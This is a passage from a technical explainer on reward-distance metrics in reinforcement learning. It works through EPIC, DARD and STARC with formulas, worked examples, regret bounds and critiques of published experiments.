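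The state-only case gives a useful shortcut. Subtracting a mean doesn't affect a correlation, so if both rewards depend only on s', one can skip canonicalization and correlate them directly. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this to evaluate a reward model built on CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a text. If the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is

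ρ = (μ₁ − μ₀)√(p(1 − p))/σ,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's mean scores in goal states and in other states, p is the share of goal states in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shortcut for a benchmark of 2,454 trajectories in five text-based environments, computing the distance along each trajectory and averaging the results. The shortcut is exact only if the reward depends on the state alone, but the paper's predictors may also use earlier observations and actions. If such a predictor's output contained shaping, the shortcut would count it as error, whereas the full EPIC formula would remove it.

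### From canonical rewards to a distance

The last step is to choose a coverage distribution over transitions, compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on it, and take the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It obeys the triangle inequality because it is half the root-mean-square difference between the two canonical rewards after each is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

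The R(s,a) model from the previous section learned 0 for x and 0.5 for y. Its average is 0.25, so its canonical form is −0.25 for x and 0.25 for y. The canonical true reward is 0.75 or −1.25 for x, depending on the next state, and 0.25 for y. With uniform coverage, the average product of the two is

¼[0.75 × (−0.25) + (−1.25) × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25] = 0.0625.

The standard deviations are 0.75 and 0.25, so the correlation is 0.0625/(0.75 × 0.25) = 1/3, and the EPIC distance is √(1/3) ≈ 0.577.

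The next table does the same for some other rewards from the example. "Even dynamics" means that both actions lead to each state with probability 1/2. "Uneven dynamics" means that x leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and y is unchanged.

| Reward compared with the true one | Correlation | EPIC distance | Regret, even dynamics | Regret, uneven dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
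| Learned R(s') | 0.67 | 0.41 | up to 5 | 0 |
| Learned R(s,a) | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0 | 3 |
| Redistributed version | −0.90 | 0.98 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative of the true reward | −1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

(The learned R(s) was constant, so its correlation with the true reward isn't defined.)

EPIC places the learned R(s,a) more than halfway from the true reward to its opposite, even though the learned reward has no regret under the even dynamics, where it was trained. The redistributed version is almost at the maximum distance from the true reward, although the two order all policies identically under the uneven dynamics. EPIC is computed without the dynamics, so it counts every disagreement about an individual next state.

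When a reward model R(s,a) learns shaping averaged over next states, that shaping also changes the model's EPIC distance from the true reward. Adding averaged shaping to the learned R(s,a), as in the previous section, changes this distance to 0.40 with Φ(2) = 10 and to 0.91 with Φ(2) = −10.

### Sparse, Dense, Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues compare four reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid. The EPIC distance between two of them, "Dense" and "Sparse", is 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse. The two look like different tasks because Dense gives some reward on most moves and Sparse on few.

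The EPIC distance between the "Path" and "Cliff" rewards is 0.27. Their optimal policies differ only if moves can slip, so comparing policies trained in an environment where moves always succeed would not distinguish the two rewards.

The coverage distribution in this comparison contained only the 45 transitions that can happen without slipping. EPIC still detected the difference because the rewards here depend only on where the agent starts and ends up. The agent gets the same large penalty whether it slips onto the penalty square or walks onto it on purpose, and the 45 transitions include walking onto it. If the penalty had applied only to slips, no transition in the coverage distribution would have had that penalty, and the difference could have affected the EPIC distance only through the averages in the canonical form.

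### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small environment one can compute all the averages exactly. In a large one, Gleave and colleagues estimate them with two batches of samples:

1. Draw N_V transitions (s,a,s') from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw N_M pairs (b,z) of an action b and a state z from the action and state distributions.
3. For each transition in the first batch, average R(s',b,z) and R(s,b,z) over the second batch. The estimated canonical reward is R(s,a,s') plus γ times the average from s', minus the average from s.
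4. Do this for both reward functions and compute the Pearson distance between the results.

The algorithm leaves out the constant −γm̄, since correlations ignore constants. It takes time proportional to N_V × N_M.

Every transition uses the same second batch, so shaping changes every estimated canonical reward by the same amount, γ²Φ̂ − γΦ̂, where Φ̂ is the average of Φ(z) over that batch. Adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so shaping cancels exactly even if the second batch is tiny, as long as both reward functions use the same one. Sampling error only affects the measured size of real differences between the reward functions.

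EPIC needs few steps in the environment but many reward queries. With 32,768 samples in each batch, it takes about 65,000 samples and a billion queries. This is fine for a small neural network but can take a lot of compute for a large one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses only 1,024 transitions and 128 samples for the averages.

### Two simpler alternatives

Gleave and colleagues test EPIC against two baselines of their own. *Episode return correlation* (ERC) adds up each reward function over whole episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. Shaping changes the total by −Φ(s₀) in a long episode. This doesn't affect the distance if every episode begins in the same state, but if the starting state varies, large shaping can push the distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1. *Nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC) searches all shaped and rescaled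 versions of one reward for the version closest to the other, then divides the distance between them by the distance from the zero reward. The result isn't always symmetric, and in large environments the search relies on gradient descent, which may not find the nearest point.

They tried all three distances in PointMass, a task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and another is a shaped version of it, so the correct distance between them is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, while ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC 0.58. The table shows the resources used for 25 comparisons and, for scale, those used to train policies on the same rewards.

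| Method | Time | Reward queries | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 17 million | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1.9 hours | 1.1 billion | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 6.6 million | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 75 million | 0.316 |
| Training policies, 3 runs per reward | 4.1 hours | 75 million | – |

In PointMass, ERC's confidence interval is narrow but lies around the wrong value. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ERC captures a similarity that EPIC misses. EPIC puts every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, which is the distance it gives uncorrelated rewards. ERC gives a smaller distance when the running and backflipping rewards both reward movement in the same direction.

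### How much regret can a small distance hide?

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret. Let R be the true reward and D its EPIC distance from a learned one. If the agent follows an optimal policy for the learned reward, then

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution, and K measures how well that distribution covers the transitions that optimal policies make. K is the smallest number such that, for every transition, K times its coverage probability is at least the probability that an optimal policy for either reward makes that transition at any given time step. If an optimal policy is certain to make a transition at some step and its coverage probability is 1/405, then K is at least 405. If its coverage probability is zero, no such K exists and there is no bound.

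The constant 16 is the product of three factors, 2, 2 and 4. Under any one policy, the returns of two rewards differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times their average absolute difference on the coverage distribution. Comparing two optimal policies uses this bound twice, which gives the first 2. For canonical rewards rescaled to size 1, the average absolute difference is at most the root-mean-square difference, which is 2D, and this gives the second 2. Finally, undoing the rescaling multiplies by the size of the canonical true reward, which is at most 4‖R‖ because the canonical form is a sum of four terms, each no larger than ‖R‖.

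Under uniform coverage, K is at most the number of triples, so a single bound holds for all dynamics on the same states and actions, and regret must go to zero as the distance does. For continuous states and actions, Gleave and colleagues must assume that rewards don't change too abruptly. Otherwise two rewards could differ only on a path so thin that the coverage distribution gives it no weight, and an optimal policy might follow that path.

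Numerically, though, the bound is nearly useless. In the grid with nine states, five actions and γ = 0.99, K can be 405 under uniform coverage of all 405 triples, so the factor in front of ‖R‖D is 16 × 405 × 100 = 648,000. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200. The bound is tighter than this only if D is below about 0.0003. In the two-state example, the bound on the learned R(s,a)'s regret under the uneven dynamics is 584, while the worst possible regret is 3.

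Covering only the 45 transitions that can happen reduces the factor to 16 × 45 × 100 = 72,000, so D must be below about 0.003. But the proof doesn't quite apply to this case. It assumes that the canonical reward averages to zero over the coverage distribution, which the formula guarantees only if coverage draws s, a and s' independently from the distributions used for canonicalization. Skalse and colleagues note that the original paper is ambiguous about this requirement. The last factor of 4 may not hold either, because a reward can be huge on impossible transitions, which affect the canonical form through the averages but don't count towards ‖R‖.

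Both problems go away if we leave the bound in terms of σ, the standard deviation of the canonical true reward over the coverage distribution. Centring a reward only shifts it by a constant, so the first two steps still work, and the result is

regret ≤ 4KσD/(1 − γ)

for any coverage distribution with a finite K. On the grid with 45 transitions the factor is 18,000σ. In the two-state example the bound falls from 584 to 139, which is still far above 3. (Skalse and colleagues also object to measuring regret against ‖R‖ in the first place, a separate matter that led to STARC.)

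*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats a reward model as better if its EPIC distance to the true reward is lower, and papers commonly use EPIC this way. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a vision-language model lowered its EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment tested. Because EPIC ignores shaping, the paper fairly concludes that the improvement wasn't just helpful shaping. But only experiments can support the claim that a reward at a distance of 0.3 will train a better policy than one at 0.4, because the regret bound rules out nothing at such distances.

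### Large distances without regret

Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance can offer the converse guarantee, that a large distance means a large regret, for every environment. In their example, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does. They say all policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

This is true only of rewards that ignore the action. Under the even dynamics in the two-state example, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, yet always taking y yields 5 and always taking x yields 0. The conclusion still holds, because a few rewards are enough to establish it. One example is a reward that gives 1 for arriving in state 1 and −1 for arriving in state 2, paired with its negative. Their EPIC distance is 1, the maximum. Under the even dynamics, every policy has an expected return of 0 by both rewards,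 so there is no regret. If a positive distance guaranteed regret in every environment, the distance between these two rewards would have to be 0.

The argument depends on letting the environment vary while the distance stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to a distance that takes the dynamics into account. EPIC can also be positive for two rewards that agree in every environment. Skalse and colleagues prove this with the pair described earlier, which reward one action in one state and swap the values 1 and 0.5 between two outcomes. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is 0.36.

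A reward that is far from the true one by EPIC distance may still train a good policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured this distance between a benchmark's reference reward and the rewards produced by successive rounds of automated design. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was close to zero, at −0.08 on a set of ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on MuJoCo tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. Some of these rewards may teach the same skill in different ways. The coverage distribution could also explain the weak correlation, since the transitions came from an already competent policy, and a policy in training makes many transitions that a competent one does not.

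## Removing shaping with a transition model: DARD

EPIC's averages include the rewards of many impossible transitions. This causes no trouble if someone has written the reward function as code. A learned reward function also returns a number for every triple, but it hasn't been trained to give the right number for transitions that could never have appeared in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward model trained on ordinary robot data will probably return a meaningless reward for this.

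Wulfe and colleagues propose DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). Like EPIC, it is unaffected by shaping and positive scaling. But DARD gets the next states in its averages from a transition model, so it uses the rewards of far fewer impossible transitions. Unlike EPIC, DARD depends on the dynamics, so Wulfe and colleagues assume that the dynamics stay about the same between training and deployment.

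### The formula

Let A be a random action, S' a state that the agent reaches from s by a random action, and S'' a state that it reaches from s' by the action A. The DARD canonical form of a reward function R is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

This is EPIC's formula with different next states. Shaping again cancels term by term.

| Term | What the shaping adds to it |
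|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s',A,S'')] | γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s,A,S')] | −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s) |
| −E[γR(S',A,S'')] | −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')] |

The first three rows leave γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γE[Φ(S')]. To cancel both parts, the last term has to be a reward for going from S' to S''.

The agent may be unable to go from S' to S'', because S'' is a successor of s', not of S'. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) identifies this term as the one most likely to involve impossible transitions.

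Suppose an agent on a 3 × 3 grid moves from the centre (s) to the square on its right (s'). It has five actions (four moves and staying put), and a move into a wall leaves it in place. DARD's averages over moves from s and from s' use 10 triples, all of them possible. EPIC's versions use 90 triples, of which only 10 are possible. DARD's last term uses 25 triples, one for each combination of S' and A, and only 6 are possible. In one of the other 19, the agent takes the action "up" from the left-hand square and lands in the top right corner. However, S' and S'' are never more than three moves apart on a grid of any size, whereas EPIC's jumps can cross the whole grid.

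(These counts follow Wulfe and colleagues' implementation, which draws the action leading to S' separately from A.)

If the reward depends only on the current state, the first and third terms cancel, and the canonical form is

R(s) + γR(s') − R(s) − γE[R(S')] = γ(R(s') − E[R(S')]).

EPIC's version is γ(R(s') − R̄), where R̄ is the average of R over all states. DARD instead subtracts the average over the states the agent can reach from s, so it measures how much better this step turned out than a random step from s. This local comparison works well in some environments and badly in others.

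### Two experiments with learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent accelerates towards a goal while avoiding other balls that bounce around. The true reward is positive when the agent gets close enough to the goal, after which the agent and the goal move to new random positions. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. The true reward includes a bonus for being at the target and penalties for distance from it and for large actions.

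In each environment they collected transitions, trained reward models on them, and measured each model's distance from the true reward. They then trained a policy on each model and added up the true reward the policy received. They repeated the whole procedure five times and averaged the results.

The two ordinary learned models were a regression model and a preference model. The regression model learned from a reward label for each transition. These labels came from a shaped version of the true reward, to give the distances some shaping to remove. The preference model learned from pairs of trajectories, each labeled by which trajectory had the higher true return.

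Two further reward functions served as controls. "Feasibility" equals the shaped reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. "Regress-OOD" (for "out of distribution") is a regression model trained on shuffled data, with each state paired with actions and next states from elsewhere in the data, so that its training included the kinds of impossible transitions that EPIC uses.

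The table gives the distances, multiplied by 1,000, on transitions from a policy that acts at random. On this scale, uncorrelated rewards are 707 apart.

| Reward function | Bouncing Balls: DARD | EPIC | Return | Reacher: DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
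| Regress-OOD | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preference | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the regression model and the true reward is 690, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05. The policy trained on this model did as well as the one trained on the shaped reward. Even the plain Pearson distance, which does not remove shaping, was lower, at 642.

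The Regress-OOD control shows that EPIC's error comes from the reward model's predictions on impossible transitions. Training the model on such transitions hardly changes the return, but it cuts the EPIC distance from 690 to 14.4 in Bouncing Balls and from 182 to 27.3 in Reacher. This fix usually isn't practical, because the experimenters had a program that could label any triple, whereas people would struggle to assign rewards to impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting.

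The Feasibility control supports the same point with a reward that has no errors on possible transitions. DARD's score of exactly 0 is a little surprising, because its last term also uses impossible transitions, and noise there should have produced a small positive distance. The feasibility check was presumably loose enough to let short jumps pass. If so, the control doesn't test the last term. The regression models are more informative. In Reacher, DARD gives 49.7 for ordinary training and 30.9 for training on shuffled data, with similar returns. Wulfe and colleagues attribute this gap to the slightly unrealistic transitions that DARD still uses.

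In Reacher, the policy trained on the preference model collected much less reward than the one trained on the regression model, 32.8 against 82.3. DARD correctly places the preference model further from the true reward, while EPIC places it nearer. But the two EPIC distances differ by only 17, with standard errors of 10.8 and 3.9, so EPIC's wrong ranking may be due to chance. EPIC more clearly fails to separate a good model from a bad one. The DARD distances differ by less, 13.8, but their standard errors are only about 2.

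Returns in Bouncing Balls are a poor test of any distance. The true reward has a distance of 0 from itself by definition, yet training on it gives the lowest return in the table, because the agent learns more easily from a shaped reward than from one that appears only at the goal.

Some choices in these experiments also favour DARD. In Bouncing Balls, the reward models received hand-picked features that included the squared distance each ball moved between s and s'. If a ball usually moves 1 unit per step but EPIC averages over a transition in which it moves 100 units, that feature is 10,000 times its usual size. Wulfe and colleagues say they chose the features to be prone to such errors. In Reacher, the models received the raw state, action and next state, and EPIC's error was much smaller.

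To cover a wider range of rewards, they also generated 128 random reward functions for Reacher by varying the weights on its three components. Rewards with smaller DARD distances generally trained better policies, largely because of the weight on the bonus for reaching the target. When that weight was negative, the policy learned to stay away from the target. Exceptions included rewards with a small distance that relied almost entirely on the bonus, which the agent rarely found in the time available. All these rewards were formulas rather than learned, so the experiment doesn't test how DARD handles errors on impossible transitions.

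### When the transition model is wrong

Reacher has a simulator that can serve as an exact transition model. For Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues used a simple approximation in which every ball keeps its velocity. They also trained neural networks on data from random actions to predict the next state in both environments. On random-action transitions, using these learned models changed the distances only slightly, from 28.4 to 29.0 for the regression model in Bouncing Balls and from 49.7 to 46.6 in Reacher. DARD needs only one-step predictions, so a model's errors can't build up over a long simulated run.

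The exception was Reacher with transitions from an expert policy, where the learned transition model reduced the regression model's distance from 184 to 143 and the preference model's from 251 to 210. An expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, so a small error in the predicted position can decide whether the bonus applies. The transition model tended to overestimate how far the tip would move, because a squared-error loss gives little weight to errors in very small movements. This often put the predicted tip well outside the bonus region, where the reward is easier to learn, so the reward models looked better than they were.

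Errors in the transition model can't separate two rewards that differ only by shaping on every triple. The cancellation in the table above uses no property of the transition model, so it works even if every prediction is wrong. For other pairs of rewards, Wulfe and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake:

- **False difference.** The two rewards agree on every possible transition, but the model predicts impossible ones on which they disagree.
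- **False agreement.** The two rewards disagree on some possible transitions, but the model never predicts them. A model trained on ordinary driving, for example, may never predict a collision. DARD may then miss a disagreement about collisions, unless the transitions on which it compares the rewards include some.

Even with an exact transition model, DARD can fail to recognize two rewards as equivalent when they agree on all possible transitions, because its last term can involve impossible ones. Wulfe and colleagues' claim that it would recognize them is therefore too strong. On the grid above, changing the reward of one of the 19 impossible triples by λ changes the canonical reward of an ordinary move by γλ/25 if all five actions are equally likely.

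Because of the cancellation, the formula can also use the deployment dynamics when they are known. But if those dynamics lead to transitions unlike those in the training data, DARD will rely on the learned reward where it is least reliable. Wulfe and colleagues suggest uses in which the dynamics stay the same. For example, a company could retrain a reward model on new data and compare it with the version in use. A large distance would be a reason to inspect the new model before deploying it.

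### Why DARD fails in Point Maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in Point Maze, where the agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Wulfe and colleagues tried DARD there and found that it gave a much larger distance than EPIC for a regression model. They then made each timestep five times longer and repeated the comparison. The distances are again multiplied by 1,000 and are computed on transitions from random actions.

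| Environment | DARD | EPIC | Pearson distance without canonicalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Point Maze | 195 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Timestep five times longer | 16.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The difference follows from the state-only formula, in which DARD subtracts the average reward of the states around s from R(s'). If the agent moves only a tiny distance per step and the reward changes smoothly, these two values are almost equal, so the subtraction removes nearly all of the true reward. It doesn't shrink the reward model's errors in the same way. EPIC subtracts one overall average, so the large differences between distant states remain.

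Suppose an agent walks along a line from 0 to 1, moving left or right by a fixed amount at each step, and the true reward is minus its position. A learned reward has the right value at each position plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true reward's standard deviation over the whole line is 0.29, which dwarfs the error, and the EPIC distance is 17 on the same scale. With a step of 0.01, what remains of the true reward after DARD's subtraction is only ±0.01, while the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.007, and the DARD distance is 303. Steps of 0.05 bring it down to 70, and EPIC stays at 17. (A neural network's errors at neighbouring positions tend to be similar and partly cancel, so the effect would usually be milder.)

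The reward in Point Maze also depends on the action. Any part of a reward that depends only on the action, such as a penalty for large accelerations, keeps its full size in both canonical forms. With short timesteps, DARD therefore gives such penalties more weight relative to the agent's position than EPIC does.

Wulfe and colleagues also point out that Point Maze suits EPIC unusually well. The true reward doesn't depend on the next state, so a model trained on it learns to ignore the next state too. The model then gives an impossible transition the same reward as a possible one with the same state and action. They also trained the model on the unshaped reward, which left little shaping to remove, and the plain Pearson distance was the smallest of the three distances.

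DARD's 195 may not be entirely a mistake, because the policy trained on the regression model had a return of −8.0, compared with −4.7 for the policy trained on the true reward. But Gleave and colleagues had obtained −5.5 and −5.2 in the same comparison, and Wulfe and colleagues could not reproduce those returns, so the poor policy may be due to the training.

Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. They had adapted Reacher to meet this condition by adding the bonus for reaching the target and lengthening the timestep. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. The experiments support this claim for learned rewards that use the next state, in environments where single steps matter. EPIC is the better choice for a smooth reward that ignores the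 next state.

### Does a small DARD distance guarantee anything?

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no regret bound and that its canonical form is not a shaped version of the original reward. A shaping term is a function of s' minus a function of s, but E[R(S',A,S'')] depends on s and s' jointly and generally can't be written this way. As a result, the canonical reward may not order policies as the original does, and canonicalizing it again can change it. They also say it is unclear whether two rewards with the same canonical form must differ only by shaping.

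They must, if there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. The formula is linear, so we need only consider the difference F between the two rewards, whose canonical form is zero. Let u(s) be the expected return, according to F, of acting at random from state s. Add the shaping term γu(s') − u(s) to F and call the result Q. Shaping doesn't affect the canonical form, so Q's is also zero. In addition, the average Q-reward for a random action is now zero in every state, because u(s) equals the average F-reward in s plus γ times the average of u over next states. This removes the second and third terms of the formula and leaves

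Q(s,a,s') = γE[Q(S',A,S'')].

Every value of Q is thus γ times an average of values of Q. With γ = 0.9, the largest absolute value of Q is at most 0.9 times itself, so Q must be zero everywhere, which means F was a shaping term.

If the coverage distribution includes every triple, then, a DARD distance of zero means that the two rewards order policies identically under any dynamics. (Correlation also ignores constant shifts, but a similar argument shows that a shift can't hide a real difference.)

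However, the guarantee fails because Wulfe and colleagues compare rewards on transitions that happen. In an environment with two states, for example, suppose the action "stay" keeps the agent in its current state and "switch" moves it to the other. The true reward is 1 for arriving in state 1 and −1 for arriving in state 2. On possible transitions, a learned reward reverses this preference, giving −0.1 for arriving in state 1 and 0.1 for arriving in state 2. On impossible transitions, such as a "stay" that moves the agent, it gives 1 if the agent starts in state 1 and −1 if it starts in state 2.

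With equally likely actions and γ = 0.9, the last term of the formula adds 0.45 to the learned reward on arrival in state 1 and subtracts 0.45 on arrival in state 2. The second and third terms are zero. The learned reward's canonical form is then 0.35 for state 1 and −0.35 for state 2, while the true reward's is 1 and −1. The two canonical forms are perfectly correlated, so the DARD distance is zero. But an agent trained on the learned reward goes to state 2 and stays there, getting a true return of −10 instead of 10. EPIC gives a distance of 0.46 on the same transitions. Its canonical form is a shaped version of the reward, so it can't hide a disagreement on possible transitions in this way.

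This example shows that when coverage contains only possible transitions, no bound can guarantee that regret goes to zero as the DARD distance does. The example is contrived, since the errors on impossible transitions must be large and line up with the true reward. The small gap between the two regression models in Reacher suggests that the last term is usually less harmful.

DARD can also be too large. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that visits three states in a fixed cycle, whatever it does, and two reward functions that are zero on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, the first function gives 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and the second swaps these values. No policy earns anything under either function, so both functions order policies identically, but the DARD distance between them is positive. It is 0.998 if every triple has equal weight.

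In this example, restricting coverage to possible transitions answers the objection from Skalse and colleagues. They draw s and s' independently in the final comparison, so two-thirds of the triples they compare are impossible. On possible transitions, both canonical rewards are zero, so there is nothing to correlate. Their broader objection, that impossible transitions can influence the last term, still holds on the 3 × 3 grid. In their tests on random environments, DARD tracked regret about as well as EPIC did.

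### Rewards that are equivalent only under the given dynamics

The DARD and EPIC formulas are equivalent in the two-state example because, under the training dynamics, both actions lead to each state with probability 1/2, which is also how EPIC draws its states. With uniform coverage, the distance between the true reward and the learned R(s,a) is again 0.577, even though the two rewards order all policies identically under those dynamics. The learned reward replaces the rewards of 1 and −1 for x with their average of 0. This is a next-state redistribution, which DARD doesn't remove.

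After the change in dynamics, the same thing happens with the redistributed reward from the first table, which gives 0.7 or 1.7 for x. This reward is equivalent to the true reward when x leads to state 1 with probability 0.9. Even when the formula uses exactly those dynamics, the DARD distance between the two rewards is 0.98 under uniform coverage and 0.89 on transitions sampled by acting at random. DARD's inputs are enough to show that the rewards are equivalent, but it uses the dynamics only to choose which rewards to average.

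## Removing next-state dependence as well: STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove next-state redistribution as well as shaping, so two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they order all policies identically under the given dynamics. Each distance canonicalizes the two rewards, normalizes them and measures how far apart the results are. Skalse and colleagues set a requirement for each step.

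- The canonicalization must be linear. It may change a reward only by shaping and redistribution, and it must remove both completely.
- The length that divides the canonical reward can be any norm on the canonical rewards.
- The final distance must agree with some norm up to constant factors. The angle between two rewards qualifies, for example.

### Replacing rewards by advantages

The easiest canonicalization to compute is *Value-Adjusted Levelling* (VAL). Fix any policy, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward R. Then

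C(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is a random next state drawn from the dynamics for s and a. The right-hand side doesn't contain s', so the canonical reward depends only on the state and action.

E[R(s,a,S') + γV(S')] is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and following the fixed policy afterwards. Subtracting V(s) gives the policy's advantage function, which came up earlier in adversarial IRL.

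Redistribution does not change C(R), because C(R) depends on R only through averages over next states. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S') − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V by Φ in every state. This raises −V(s) by Φ(s) and lowers γV(S') by γΦ(S'), which cancels the added terms. C removes only differences due to shaping and redistribution, because C(R) is R after shaping with V and averaging over next states.

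In the two-state example with uneven dynamics, x leads to state 1 with probability 0.9. Suppose the fixed policy chooses x and y equally often. The true reward averages 0.8 for x and 0.5 for y, so the policy's average reward is 0.65 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, V is 6.5 in both states. The canonical reward for x is 0.8 − 6.5 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 0.15, and for y it is −0.15.

For the shaped version with Φ(2) = 10, V is 6.5 in state 1 and −3.5 in state 2, and the average reward for x in state 1 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. The canonical reward is 1.7 − 6.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 6.5 − 0.1 × 3.5) = 0.15, as before.

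The learned R(s,a), which is 0 for x and 0.5 for y, has the canonical form −0.25 for x and 0.25 for y under any dynamics. Under the even training dynamics, the true reward has the same canonical form, so the distance is 0. Under the uneven dynamics, the two canonical forms point in opposite directions, so the distance is 1, the maximum. The next table uses half the L2 distance for the last step.

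| Reward compared with the true one | EPIC | STARC, even dynamics | Regret, even | STARC, uneven dynamics | Regret, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned R(s) | – | 0.5 | up to 5 | 0.5 | up to 3 |
| Learned R(s') | 0.41 | 0.5 | up to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned R(s,a) | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Redistributed version | 0.98 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

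STARC matches regret in every row, but the example makes this easy. Apart from shaping, none of these rewards depends on the state the agent is leaving, so canonicalization and normalization leave only which action is better. The distance is 0 if the same action is better under both rewards, 1 if different actions are better, and 0.5 if the actions are equally good under one of the rewards.

### The shortest equivalent reward

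Another way to canonicalize is to pick the shortest reward that differs from R only by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues call this the *minimal* canonicalization and show that it leads to tighter regret bounds. For the L2 length, weighted or not, there is exactly one shortest reward, just as there is one point on a plane closest to the origin. With some other norms, such as the L∞ norm, which measures a reward by its largest absolute value, several equivalent rewards can tie for shortest.

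Unlike VAL, the minimal form can still depend on the next state. Suppose x has an average reward of 0.8 under the uneven dynamics. Giving 0.8 for both next states isn't the shortest way to achieve this. Giving 0.88 for state 1 and 0.10 for state 2 has the same average, and its L2 length is 0.88 instead of 1.13. In general the shortest choice is proportional to the probability of each next state, so impossible transitions get zero. (Shaping can then shorten the whole reward further.)

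The minimal form is convenient for proofs, and Skalse and Abate use it as their standard. But Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it takes too much computation.

The STARC experiments use environments with 32 states and 4 actions. At that size, a canonicalization of this kind reduces a transition reward from 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 dimensions to 96. Shaping has one free number per state, so removing it eliminates 32 dimensions. Redistribution can change the 32 next-state rewards of each state-action pair in 31 independent directions, because their average has to stay the same. Removing this freedom for all 128 pairs eliminates another 3,968. The remaining 96 dimensions are the relative advantages of the actions, three for each state.

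EPIC and DARD work with all 4,064 dimensions, but under any one set of dynamics, about 98% of these do not affect how the policies rank.

### Soundness and completeness

The main argument for STARC is a pair of guarantees about regret, broadly defined. Suppose someone replaces a policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ has at least as high an expected return under R₂. If J₁ is expected return under R₁, the loss is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). The *worst-case regret* is the largest loss over all such pairs of policies, and the *range* of R₁ is the difference between its highest and lowest expected return.

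A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

worst-case regret ≤ U × range × d(R₁,R₂).

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that

worst-case regret ≥ L × range × d(R₁,R₂).

(Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies have equal value under each.) So a small distance is sufficient for low regret if d is sound, and necessary if d is complete. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete.

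The proof of soundness starts like the one for EPIC's regret bound. When d is half the L2 distance, the proof shows that the worst-case regret is at most 4d/(1 − γ) times the length of the canonical R₁.

The last step replaces that length with the range. A nonzero canonical reward gives some policies a higher return than others, because canonicalization removes everything that doesn't affect the ordering. The range is therefore a norm on canonical rewards. On a finite-dimensional space, any two norms are within constant factors of each other, so the length is at most a constant times the range.

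In the two-state example under the uneven dynamics, the canonical true reward has an L2 length of 0.42, and the bound is about 17d. The range is 3, so the bound is informative only when d is below 0.18. This is still loose, but much tighter than the corresponding bounds for EPIC.

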